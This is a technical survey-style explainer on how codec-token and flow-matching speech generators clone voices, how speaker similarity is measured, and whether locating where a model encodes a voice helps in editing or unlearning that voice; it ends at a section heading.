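# Where codec-token and flow-matching speech generators encode timbre and speaker identity

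## How these generators turn a reference recording into a new utterance

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems turn written text into spoken audio. Voice cloning is a branch of TTS in which the audio must also sound like a particular person. The survey *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) sorts cloning methods by how much of that person's speech they need. Speaker adaptation fine-tunes a model on the person's recordings. Few-shot cloning does the same with at most about five minutes of audio. Zero-shot cloning leaves the model's weights unchanged and works from one short clip, often about three seconds long. Codec-token and flow-matching generators clone voices zero-shot, using a clip called the reference recording, or acoustic prompt. The generator has to copy the speaker's timbre from this clip, and usually some of the prosody (rhythm, intonation and stress). Timbre is the quality that makes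 two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch.

A second of audio at a common sampling rate holds 24,000 numbers, which is a lot for a large network to predict one by one. So generators first produce a more compact description of the sound, which another network converts into a waveform. Most use either the sequence of discrete tokens that a neural audio codec produces or a mel spectrogram. A mel spectrogram is a grid that gives the energy in each of 80 or 100 frequency bands about every hundredth of a second, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. The network that turns a spectrogram back into sound is called a vocoder.

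### The codec and its levels

A neural audio codec compresses sound with neural networks instead of hand-designed rules. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) divides the codec into an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder. The encoder converts the waveform into a series of vectors, one per short frame of audio. The quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a stored list, the codebook, so that the entry's index can represent the vector. The decoder rebuilds the waveform from these entries. Developers usually train all three together, using a loss that measures the difference between input and output, and a separate network that tries to tell the reconstruction from real audio. Picking the nearest entry has no usable gradient, so a common trick is to copy the gradient past the quantizer unchanged.

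To describe speech finely with a single codebook, the list would have to be very long. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) uses several short lists in stages. For a frame $z$ and codebooks $m = 1, \dots, M$ with entries $c^{(m)}_k$, it runs as follows:

$$r^{(1)} = z, \qquad q^{(m)} = \arg\min_k \lVert r^{(m)} - c^{(m)}_k \rVert^2, \qquad r^{(m+1)} = r^{(m)} - c^{(m)}_{q^{(m)}}$$

$$\hat z = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c^{(m)}_{q^{(m)}}$$

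Here $r^{(m)}$ is the residual, the part of the frame that earlier levels have not captured, and $q^{(m)}$ is the index, or token, that level $m$ contributes.

For example, suppose a frame has only two dimensions, $z = (2.3, 0.9)$, and the level-1 codebook holds (0, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Their squared distances from $z$ are 6.5, 0.1 and 1.3, so the quantizer picks (2, 1). The residual is (2.3, 0.9) − (2, 1) = (0.3, −0.1). If the level-2 codebook holds (0.25, 0), (0, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0), the entry nearest the residual is (0.25, 0). A two-level codec stores only the two indices, and the decoder adds their entries to get (2, 1) + (0.25, 0) = (2.25, 1). The distance between the frame and its approximation is 0.32 after one level and 0.11 after two.

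The level-2 entry (0.25, 0) is a correction to whichever entry level 1 chose and doesn't describe a sound by itself. The same level-2 index would stand for a different sound in a frame whose first entry was (3, 0). In plain RVQ, the decoder receives only the sum of the entries.

Real codecs differ in frame rate and in the number and size of their codebooks. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used EnCodec, which produces 75 vectors a second and, in that paper's setup, quantizes each with eight codebooks of 1,024 entries. Ten seconds of speech become a grid of 750 by 8 indices. Each index takes ten bits, so the codec uses 6,000 bits a second. The newer tokenizer described in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) produces only 12.5 vectors a second but quantizes each with 16 codebooks of 2,048 entries,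 for a total of about 2,200 bits a second. It also departs from the plain recursion by quantizing the first level separately and training that level to match a self-supervised speech model. Other tokenizers replace the stages with a single codebook, or round each dimension of the vector to a fixed set of values (finite scalar quantization).

### Predicting codec tokens

Once speech is a grid of index numbers, a network can predict it much as a language model predicts words. Wang and colleagues' system, VALL-E, established the approach in 2023 with 60,000 hours of English audiobook speech from about 7,000 speakers. It divides the grid between two transformers (the standard architecture of language models). Write $x$ for the phonemes of the text, $\tilde C$ for the token grid of the reference recording and $C$ for the grid the system has to generate, with one row per frame and one column per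 level. Then

$$p(C \mid x, \tilde C) = \prod_{t} p\big(c_{t,1} \mid c_{<t,1}, \tilde C_{:,1}, x\big)\; \prod_{j=2}^{8} p\big(c_{:,j} \mid C_{:,<j}, \tilde C, x\big)$$

An autoregressive model computes the first product, generating the level-1 tokens one frame at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Another model computes the second product. It runs seven times, once per remaining level, and each run fills in that level for all frames at once. Wang and colleagues explain that people speak at different speeds, so the system has to determine how long the utterance will be. The autoregressive model does this by generating frames until it stops. Once the length is fixed, the other model can generate all the frames of each remaining level in parallel.

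Cloning a voice requires no special mechanism. At generation time, the system puts the transcript of the reference before the new text, and the level-1 tokens of the reference before the tokens to be generated. The autoregressive model then continues the recording. It was trained to continue long stretches of speech without a marked prompt, and the speaker normally stays the same within such stretches. The second model uses an explicit prompt, which is a random three-second segment of the same utterance in training and all eight levels of the reference at generation.

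Like VALL-E, Qwen3-TTS predicts level 1 with one model and the remaining levels with another, but it completes each frame before starting the next. Its backbone, the main autoregressive transformer, predicts level 1 for a single frame. A small second module, which Hu and colleagues call multi-token prediction (MTP), then predicts the other 15 levels of that frame. The backbone takes the combined features of all the levels as input for the next frame, whereas VALL-E's autoregressive model receives only level-1 tokens of past speech. Completing frames one at a time also lets the system output audio early, and the smaller version delivers its first packet after 97 milliseconds. The reference can reach the backbone as a speaker embedding or as speech with its transcript in the context.

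Some codec-token models work differently. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) gives the layouts of six current systems. "Width" in the table is the length of the vector the backbone keeps for each token.

| Model | Backbone layers | Width | Backbone predicts | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS (0.6B) | 28 | 1,024 | level 1 of 16 | 5-layer MTP module |
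| Fish S1-mini | 28 | 1,024 | level 1 of 10 | small fast transformer |
| Fish S2 Pro | 36 | 2,560 | level 1 of 10 | fast transformer, 400M parameters |
| Higgs TTS 2 | 28 | 3,072 | all 8 levels | codec decoder only |
| Higgs TTS 3 | 36 | 2,560 | all 8 levels | codec decoder only |
| CosyVoice 2 | 24 | 896 | one token stream | flow model and vocoder |

In the two Higgs models, the backbone produces all eight levels without a second module, offsetting the levels from one another across successive steps. CosyVoice 2 is a hybrid whose second half relies on flow matching.

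### Flow matching and infilling

Flow matching trains a network to turn noise into data by small moves. Let $x_1$ be the spectrogram of a real recording and $x_0$ an array of the same size filled with random Gaussian noise. The straight path between them, with flow time $t$ running from 0 to 1, is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

A point on this path moves with a velocity that never changes, $x_1 - x_0$. Training draws a recording, a noise array and a flow time at random, computes $x_t$, and asks the network $v_\theta$ for the velocity at that point, given some condition $c$ such as the text:

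$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_1} \big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\rVert^2$$

Suppose one cell of the spectrogram has a noise value of −1 and a true value of 3. The velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. At $t = 0.25$ the cell is at 0, and the correct velocity is still 4. To generate, a solver starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small multiple of the predicted velocity, $x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. With correct predictions, four steps of 0.25 would take the cell from −1 through 0, 1 and 2 to 3.

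The solver has to evaluate the network several times because its path from noise to speech bends. If the path were perfectly straight, one step of length 1 would work as well as four. It bends because many pairs of noise and speech have paths through the same point, and a squared-error loss pushes the network toward the average of their velocities. Early on, when $x_t$ is mostly noise, that average covers many possible utterances. As $t$ grows, it covers fewer, so the predicted velocity changes along the way.

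Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Voicebox*, applied this to speech, using over 50,000 hours of recordings. Their path is the one above, except that it keeps a tiny amount of noise at the speech end. They also supplied infilling, the training task that teaches a flow model to clone voices. The system masks part of a spectrogram, and the network must generate the missing part from the text and the surrounding audio. The network receives three sequences side by side, frame by frame: the noisy spectrogram $x_t$, the spectrogram with the masked part set to zero, and the text. It receives no speaker label. Since the surrounding audio comes from the same person, the network can only fill the gap convincingly if it matches the voice.

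Published versions of the loss differ in whether they include frames outside the gap. In *Time-Layer Adaptive Alignment for Speaker Similarity in Flow-Matching Based Zero-Shot TTS* (2025), Li, Han and colleagues multiply the error by the mask, so only hidden frames contribute. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), a paper on making such a model forget a voice, also includes the mask when it restates Voicebox's objective.

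Voicebox needs to know in advance how long each phoneme lasts. E2 TTS, a later model based on Voicebox, dropped that requirement: it takes plain characters and pads them with filler symbols to the length of the spectrogram. But it learned slowly and sometimes failed to match speech to text. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *F5-TTS*, kept the padded characters, set out to cure those two weaknesses, and released their code and weights. Their model passes the characters through a few convolutional layers before joining them to the audio. In training it hides between 70% and 100% of the frames. To clone a voice, it works through these steps:

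1. The system computes the reference spectrogram and joins the reference transcript to the new text.
2. It estimates the length of the new speech from the ratio of characters. If a three-second reference has a 40-character transcript and the new text has 80 characters, it reserves another six seconds, which makes about 844 frames in all.
3. It fills the whole length with noise and supplies the reference spectrogram as the unmasked part.
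4. The solver carries the noise to $t = 1$, usually in 32 steps.
5. The system discards the stretch that belongs to the reference, and a vocoder turns the remainder into sound.

Two details of the solver matter to anyone who opens the model up. The steps are not evenly spaced. At Chen and colleagues' default setting, a step at fraction $u$ of the schedule falls at flow time $t = 1 - \cos(\pi u / 2)$, so half of the steps are over by $t \approx 0.29$. "Step 16 of 32" and "$t = 0.5$" are thus quite different moments. And the network runs twice at each step, once with the text and the reference and once without them. The solver then exaggerates the difference between the two answers, a procedure called classifier-free guidance:

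$$v = v_\theta(x_t, c) + \alpha\,\big[v_\theta(x_t, c) - v_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

with $\alpha = 2$ by default. To make the second run possible, training sometimes withholds the audio context, or the audio context and the text together.

The direction of time also differs between papers. *FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) labels the noise end 1 and the speech end 0, so the same time value can refer to an early step in one paper and a late step in another.

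### Inside a transformer block

Backbones and flow networks are both, for the most part, stacks of near-identical transformer blocks. For every position in the sequence (a token in a backbone, a spectrogram frame in a flow model) the network keeps a vector of numbers. In F5-TTS and in the smaller Qwen3-TTS backbone it has 1,024 of them. Each block computes something from these vectors and adds the result back:

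$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{LN}(h))$$

LN is layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Because blocks only add to $h$, we can follow it from the first block to the last. Researchers call it the residual stream, and Diwan and colleagues take all their measurements from it. Activations are the numbers computed in the stream or inside a block during a run. They change with every input, while the weights are fixed by training.

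Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, each a linear function of its vector. A position compares its query with the keys of the others, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and receives the weighted average of the values, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of a key. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel; F5-TTS has 16 per block. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It expands the vector (to 2,048 numbers in F5-TTS), applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it again. A reference frame can therefore influence a distant frame of new speech through attention but not through the feed-forward part.

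In an autoregressive backbone, each new token can attend only to the text, the reference and the tokens already generated. A flow network generates all frames together, and each frame can attend to every other one.

F5-TTS uses a variant, the diffusion-transformer (DiT) block, which needs a way to take in the flow time. A small network converts $t$ into a scale $s_t$, a shift $b_t$ and a gate $g_t$, separately for each block, and these modify the update:

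$$h \leftarrow h + g_t \odot \mathrm{Attention}\big((1 + s_t) \odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + b_t\big)$$

The feed-forward part works the same way. The gates start at zero in training, so every block initially passes the stream through unchanged. This method is called adaLN-zero, after adaptive layer normalization and the zero starting value. VALL-E's second transformer uses a simpler form of it to take in the number of the level it has to fill.

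F5-TTS has 22 such blocks, so generating one utterance in 32 steps takes 704 block computations, or twice as many with guidance, which runs the model twice per step. Identifying an activation in a flow model therefore requires the layer, the flow step and which of the two runs it came from, while in a backbone the layer and token position are enough.

### Hybrids of the two

Li and colleagues distinguish flow-matching systems that start from text alone, like F5-TTS, from systems in which a language model first generates speech tokens and a flow model turns them into a spectrogram. The CosyVoice series is the usual example of the second design. Diwan and colleagues describe *CosyVoice 2* (2024) as using a 24-layer language model to predict a single stream of "semantic" tokens, a conditional flow model to convert them into a mel spectrogram, and a vocoder to produce the sound. The flow model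 also receives the reference recording, as both tokens and a spectrogram. Mousavi and colleagues point out that, despite their name, "semantic" tokens in speech research are closer to phonetic units and typically carry no meaning in the ordinary sense.

The flow half of a hybrid can be a U-Net, a network that shortens the sequence, processes it and lengthens it again, instead of a plain stack of DiT blocks. The CosyVoice 2 decoder that Li and colleagues trained is a U-Net with two transformer layers in the shortening stage, twelve in the middle and two in the lengthening stage.

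Hu and colleagues built Qwen3-TTS in both designs, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The 12.5 Hz version is the codec-token model with 16 levels. The 25 Hz version has one codebook of 32,768 entries and passes its tokens to a flow-matching DiT and a vocoder. They trained its tokenizer first on speech recognition and then on rebuilding spectrograms. Because the flow model needs to look ahead, the language model must generate 16 tokens before any sound can be produced. For the larger models, this raises the delay from 101 to 150 milliseconds. The hybrid design is still in use. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (July 2026) also describes a language model, a flow-matching model and a vocoder, with a tokenizer that follows the next CosyVoice version and uses finite scalar quantization.

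### Two measures: SIM and WER

Nearly every experiment on these systems reports two automatic scores. Speaker similarity (SIM) asks whether the output sounds like the right person. A speaker-verification network, built to decide whether two recordings come from one speaker, converts the generated speech and the reference speech into one vector each, their speaker embeddings. SIM is the cosine of the angle between them:

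$$\mathrm{SIM} = \frac{e_{\text{gen}} \cdot e_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert e_{\text{gen}} \rVert\, \lVert e_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The speaker-similarity score can range from −1 to 1, but a generator can't realistically be expected to reach 1, because even genuine recordings of the same speaker score lower. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 0.754 for pairs of such recordings. On the test set that Chen and colleagues assembled from audiobooks, genuine speech scores 0.69. The same speech scores 0.66 after passing through the vocoder, which matches F5-TTS's score. The score also depends on the reference used. Wang and colleagues compared the output with a version of the prompt that had been through the codec, while Chen and colleagues used original recordings.

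The SIM score also depends on the verifier used to compute it, so it means little without the verifier's name and its score for real speech. Li and colleagues scored the official CosyVoice 2 with two verifiers on English test sentences. One, a version of the speech model WavLM, gave CosyVoice 2 a score of 0.652, well below the 0.734 it gave human recordings. The other, ERes2Net, gave them nearly the same score, 0.736 for CosyVoice 2 and 0.742 for human recordings. On Chinese sentences, ERes2Net scored CosyVoice 2 higher than human recordings, 0.806 to 0.775.

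Word error rate (WER) measures whether the words came out. A speech recognizer transcribes the generated audio, and a program aligns the transcript with the intended text and counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the text. One wrong word and one missing word in a sentence of ten give 20%. For Chinese, researchers usually count characters. The recognizer's own mistakes are part of the score, so real speech does not get zero either: with Whisper, the recognizer that Chen and colleagues used for English, human recordings in one test set score 2.06% and F5-TTS 1.83%. It would be rash to conclude that F5-TTS speaks more clearly than people do. More likely its pronunciation is closer to the average the recognizer handles best.

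A generator may do well on SIM with unintelligible speech in the right timbre, or on WER with accurate speech in the wrong voice. On Chen and colleagues' audiobook test, E2 TTS, the model they set out to improve, has higher similarity than F5-TTS (0.69 to 0.66) but also more word errors (2.95% to 2.42%).

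## What it means for a model to encode a voice

A voice consists of several properties that can vary separately, but SIM compares voices as if each were a single thing. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) divides the cues people use to recognize one another into anatomical ones, which come from the body, and behavioral ones, which speakers learn.

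- Timbre is mainly anatomical. It depends largely on the size and shape of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips and nostrils, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others.
- Voice quality is the part of timbre that depends on how the vocal folds vibrate. It makes a voice breathy, creaky or harsh, and speakers can change it to some extent at will.
- Prosody belongs partly to the sentence or the mood and is partly habit, as with people who always talk fast.
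- Accent is a way of pronouncing words that a speaker shares with others from the same region, social group or first language.
- Speaker identity is the fact of who is talking. The other four are evidence for it, along with pitch range and personal quirks of articulation.

In most recordings these go together. Some pairs of recordings pull them apart:

| Two recordings of | Vocal-tract timbre | Voice quality | Prosody | Accent | Person |
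|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one person whispering, then shouting | similar | different | different | same | same |
| a skilled impersonator and the target | different | similar | similar | similar | different |
| identical twins | very similar | very similar | often similar | usually the same | different |
| one speaker in two languages | same | similar | different | different | same |

Of the features of a voice, vocal-tract timbre comes closest to identifying the speaker, though it doesn't distinguish identical twins. A person's whisper has no pitch, because the vocal folds don't vibrate, and their shout is high and loud, but both pass through the same vocal tract. An impersonator can copy melody, accent and much of the voice quality, but can do little about the length of his vocal tract. A bilingual speaker changes her sounds and rhythm when she switches languages, but her vocal tract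 stays the same.

A generator's only information about a speaker comes from recordings, so "speaker identity" inside it can only mean the combination of cues that distinguishes one person's recordings from other people's. Identical twins may have nearly the same combination, in which case removing one twin's voice would partly remove the other's.

### What speaker-verification embeddings capture and miss

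Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a verification network needs only the smallest set of cues that tells speakers apart, while a generator has to reproduce all the cues. To find out which cues the embeddings contain, they measured eleven features in recordings of about 1,200 speakers and, for each of seven embedding models, fitted a linear regression to predict each feature from the embedding. They scored each final regression on the same recordings used to fit it, so the scores may be somewhat high. The regressions predicted mean pitch and three measures of voice quality best. They failed to predict speech rate, the lengths of voiced and unvoiced stretches, and how much pitch and loudness vary.

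*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) found much the same division. A small classifier using five types of verification embedding identified the speaker about 98% of the time and the speaker's gender more than 99% of the time, but it correctly classified utterances as slow, normal or fast only about 68% of the time. The same kind of classifier reached about 88% on tempo when it used the best layer of HuBERT-XLarge, a general speech model trained without speaker labels. A generator could therefore copy a speaker's timbre but miss her rhythm entirely, with little loss in its SIM score.

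SIM also depends on properties of a recording that have nothing to do with the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues measured this with the equal error rate (EER), a verifier's error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts as often as it wrongly rejects. The EER is 50% when the verifier can't separate two groups of recordings and 0% when it separates them perfectly. When they split one speaker's recordings at random, the EER was about 50%, as it should be. Splitting them into short and long recordings lowered it to between 30% and 39%, depending on the embedding. Moderate white noise (20 decibels below the speech) lowered it to between 15% and 38%. A filter that altered the balance of low and high frequencies lowered the EER of one older embedding, GE2E, to 1%, although listeners would still hear the same person. Matching the frequency balance again returned nearly all the EERs to about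 50%.

This is a concern for voice removal because an edit that adds hiss or shortens the output can lower SIM to the opt-out speaker while the voice stays easy to recognize.

Even on clean recordings, a verifier's equal error rate (EER) does not predict how well its scores match listeners' judgments of how similar two people sound. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers under 35 conditions, combining five model setups with seven training objectives. They compared each verifier's cosine similarities with listeners' ratings, from 1 to 6, of 16,905 pairs of different speakers. Across the 35 conditions, the rank correlation between EER and agreement with listeners was +0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The training objective mattered far more. On one architecture, changing the objective raised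 agreement with listeners from 0.11 to 0.41 while the EER stayed at 1.47%.

They traced the difference to how many directions an embedding uses to spread speakers out. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the speakers' average embeddings along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective dimensionality is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

When variance is equal along $k$ directions and zero elsewhere, $d_{\text{eff}} = k$. Agreement with listeners rose as $d_{\text{eff}}$ fell, with a rank correlation of −0.95. People seem to judge similarity on few dimensions, while standard verifiers spread speakers over many. Restricting the objective that agreed least with listeners to three dimensions raised its agreement from 0.08 to 0.74. With three dimensions, EERs ranged from 13% to 37%, which is too high to be useful for verification.

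Earlier work did find that verification scores correlate with human judgment, though same-speaker pairs probably account for much of the correlation. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' data, a score that only marked each pair as "same person" or "different people" already correlated with the ratings at 0.715. But after an edit changes a voice, we want to know how close the new voice still sounds to the old one, and SIM is weakest at measuring this. Listening tests are also limited, because people who don't know the speaker find it hard to judge habits such as rhythm.

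### Four senses of "encoded"

A claim that a layer or codec level "encodes" the speaker can mean any of the following:

- Readable: a probe can identify the speaker from the activations or tokens at the site.
- Recoverable: the decoder can reproduce the voice when it receives only that part of the representation.
- Similar in geometry: recordings that are close together in a speaker encoder are also close together at the site. Researchers typically compute the similarity of every pair of recordings in both places and correlate the two sets of numbers.
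- Causal: changing the site, with everything else held fixed, changes the voice in the output.

Readability takes the least work to test and is the easiest to overrate. Chiu and colleagues note that a simple probe may miss information encoded in a complicated form, while a powerful one may compute the answer itself. If each speaker used a different microphone, a probe can also succeed by recognizing the microphone instead of the voice. Identity is readable in many places anyway. *Towards Understanding Speaker Identity Coding in Data-driven Speech Models* reports that self-supervised speech models identify speakers much better than plain acoustic features do.

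Recoverability is a stronger finding, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the representation also contains the voice. A geometric match with a speaker encoder misses whatever the encoder misses, so a site that held only a speaker's rhythm would score badly. Causal tests come closest to what someone editing a voice wants to know, but a large enough change to almost any site will damage the output so that it no longer resembles any speaker.

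A small constructed example shows that a site can encode a voice in one of these senses but not in another. Let $r = +1$ if the reference recording is of Ana and $r = -1$ if it is of Ben. This number reaches the output stage by a direct path. A site inside the network holds another number, $h$. The output has Ana's voice if the quantity in the third column is positive and Ben's if it is negative. The last two columns give the result of overwriting $h$ when the reference is of Ana.

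| Network | $h$ holds | Output depends on | Probe accuracy on $h$ | Set $h$ to 0 | Set $h$ to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a copy of $r$ | $r$ | 100% | Ana | Ana |
| B | a copy of $r$ | $h + r$ | 100% | Ana | Ben |
| C | always 0 | $h + r$ | 50% (chance) | Ana | Ben |

In network A, the speaker is perfectly readable at $h$, but the network doesn't use that information. Real networks can easily contain such leftovers, because blocks add to the residual stream and nothing forces a later block to erase information it doesn't use. Network B does use $h$, but deleting it has no effect because the direct path supplies the same information. Only a strong push in the other direction changes the voice from Ana's to Ben's. Network C reacts to every change in $h$ exactly as B does, although its $h$ never held any information about the speaker. A successful edit at a site therefore can't establish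 that the voice was encoded there. The section on autoregressive token predictors describes a gap between probing and steering in speech generators.

### From location to editing

Suppose someone wants a generator to stop producing one person's voice. A natural plan is to find where the model represents that voice and change it there. The choice of layers in TruS, a method for suppressing one voice during generation, depends on reasoning of this kind. Written out, the argument has five premises:

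1. Identity is concentrated at a site.
2. The model uses it there.
3. The site separates this speaker from similar ones.
4. No other path restores the voice.
5. Words, prosody and other voices survive the edit.

If all five hold, editing the site removes the voice and little else.

Concentration means that sites differ, so a high score at one site isn't enough to show it. The best evidence would be a voice that the decoder can rebuild from one part but not from all the others together. Similar scores at every site would refute a claim of concentration. For example, accuracy on gender stayed high in every layer of the 11 self-supervised models that Chiu and colleagues probed.

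Testing premise 2 requires an intervention, usually activation patching. The researcher runs the generator once with Ana's reference and once with Ben's, copies Ben's activations at the site into Ana's run, and listens to the output. If the voice becomes Ben's, and copying the same number of activations elsewhere has little effect, the model uses the site. If a probe can identify the speaker from the site but no intervention there affects the voice, the site is like $h$ in network A.

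Whether premise 3 holds depends on which other speakers are tested. A probe that distinguishes one woman from a group of men may be detecting only pitch. A proper test includes speakers of the same sex, age and accent, ideally relatives, and the premise fails if the edit changes their voices too. The premise may fail at every site for identical twins, because their recordings hardly differ.

Premise 4 is a claim that something doesn't exist, so no test can fully confirm it. Researchers can try to bring the voice back with other reference clips, longer clips, new text, fresh random noise and, after a weight edit, a little fine-tuning. Each failure adds some support for the premise, but a single success refutes it.

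Testing premise 5 requires WER for the words, pitch and timing measures for prosody, and both SIM and listener judgments for the retain speakers. SIM alone would miss damage to prosody because the embeddings it compares barely reflect prosody.

The five premises would together be enough for an edit to succeed, but not all of them are necessary. In network C, premises 1 and 2 are false of $h$, yet pushing $h$ still changes the voice. So locating a voice might not be necessary, or even helpful, for removing it.

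### Does location predict where an edit works?

The best-known evidence on this comes from language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested, for each of 652 facts, whether the layers that appeared to hold the fact were also the best layers to edit. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and the facts were ones it completes correctly, like "Paris is located in France".

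They located facts with Causal Tracing. The method adds noise to the model's representation of "Paris", so that the probability of "France" collapses, and then copies activations from a clean run back into a few layers. They scored each layer by the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

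If the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after restoring a layer, the effect is 0.5. The edits used ROME, which makes a small (rank-one) change to one weight matrix in one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Edit success is the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

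This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, which leaves very little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact, the task closest to removing a voice. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points of explained variance, and that was in an artificial task that used the same noised input as the tracing.

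This casts doubt on premise 2 as a guide to editing. Causal Tracing may correctly locate information during a run, and Hase and colleagues think it often does, but that is different from identifying where to intervene. Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have accumulated: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They caution that they tested short English prompts on two older models and edited only feed-forward blocks.

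Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a real case that looks like network C. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and steering those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch reproduced this result and found that the chosen heads worked clearly better than random ones under the original steering method. They then used fine-tuning to find the best possible edit for a given set of heads. With these optimized edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen 16. They also tested 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, although probes could not read truthfulness well from any of the five. The chosen heads' earlier advantage seems to have come from the original steering method being crude.

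Neither result rules out the possibility that the localization was wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They taught two language models a set of invented facts while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors, the vectors that feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. Then they made the models unlearn the facts by editing either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, editing the vectors that stored the facts gave no significant advantage (all p > 0.3). They ran only five random seeds per condition, so they could have missed a small benefit.

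In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge in a similar way and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained models on personal details of invented people, confining each group's details to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods hardly distinguished the planted weights from the rest. The best scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method that was given the right weights made the model forget email addresses about as well as the strongest existing method did, with less damage to the model's general abilities. It also held up best when the researchers fine-tuned the model on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten ones 200 times. For phone and driver's license numbers, though, the strongest existing method resisted this attack equally well.

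Lee, Hwang and colleagues applied the same method in the right and the wrong place and looked at the immediate trade-off, while Boglioni and colleagues mainly compared different methods and also tried to bring the knowledge back. Both results would make sense if location matters little for stopping an output but more for keeping it stopped (premise 4). Hong, Yu and colleagues' *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) fits this reading. They located vectors in the weights that represented particular concepts and found that standard unlearning barely changed these vectors, mostly suppressing them at run time. Removing the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made adversarial prompts less effective.

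The kind of localization may matter too. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results from editing the components with the largest effect on the output and editing the feed-forward layers that first look up the fact. Guo and colleagues expected the second approach to be more robust, because a fact that is still in the residual stream may be extractable by some other route.

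Premises 3 and 5 have also been tested in language models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models that differed in how much the knowledge to be forgotten overlapped in structure with the knowledge to be kept. With the data and the three unlearning algorithms held fixed, models with less overlap consistently lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep. A voice that shares most of its representation with similar voices should then be hard to remove without damaging them, wherever the model encodes it.

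GPT-J has to store a fact such as "Paris is located in France" in its weights, while a zero-shot generator receives the voice it clones in the reference recording and may store nothing about that speaker. Image and music generators are a closer comparison, since a prompt specifies which attribute they should produce.

Editing image generators where the prompt enters has worked well. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted Causal Tracing to Stable Diffusion. It found attributes such as style and color spread over many layers of the network that draws the image, but only one causal site in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. That site is the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject. Editing there removed artistic styles and objects in under a second, with results comparable to slower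 fine-tuning. A follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), found that causal tracing worked less well on the newer SD-XL and DeepFloyd models and proposed another way of locating attributes. Findings about where one generator encodes attributes may therefore not apply to another.

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest support for localization in audio. Patching activations in three music generators showed that a few neighboring attention layers controlled most of the musical concepts tested, including whether the singer sounded male or female. In Ace-Step, a flow-matching transformer, these were two of 24 layers. Restricting one steering method to those two layers improved its trade-off between changing the concept and preserving the music by 39%,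 while steering all the other layers instead did little. In a listening test, people preferred the restricted version's edits 47% of the time and the unrestricted version's 15%, and the rest were ties.

The benefit depended on the kind of edit. When Staniszewski and colleagues confined Concept Sliders, a weight-editing method, to the same two layers, its score fell by 21%. They suggest that this method adds new mechanisms to the model instead of using existing ones. The two layers also control tempo, mood, genre and instruments along with vocal gender. Such a site can satisfy premises 1 and 2, but removing one voice there can still be risky unless the directions for different speakers are well separated.

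## Speaker information across codec levels

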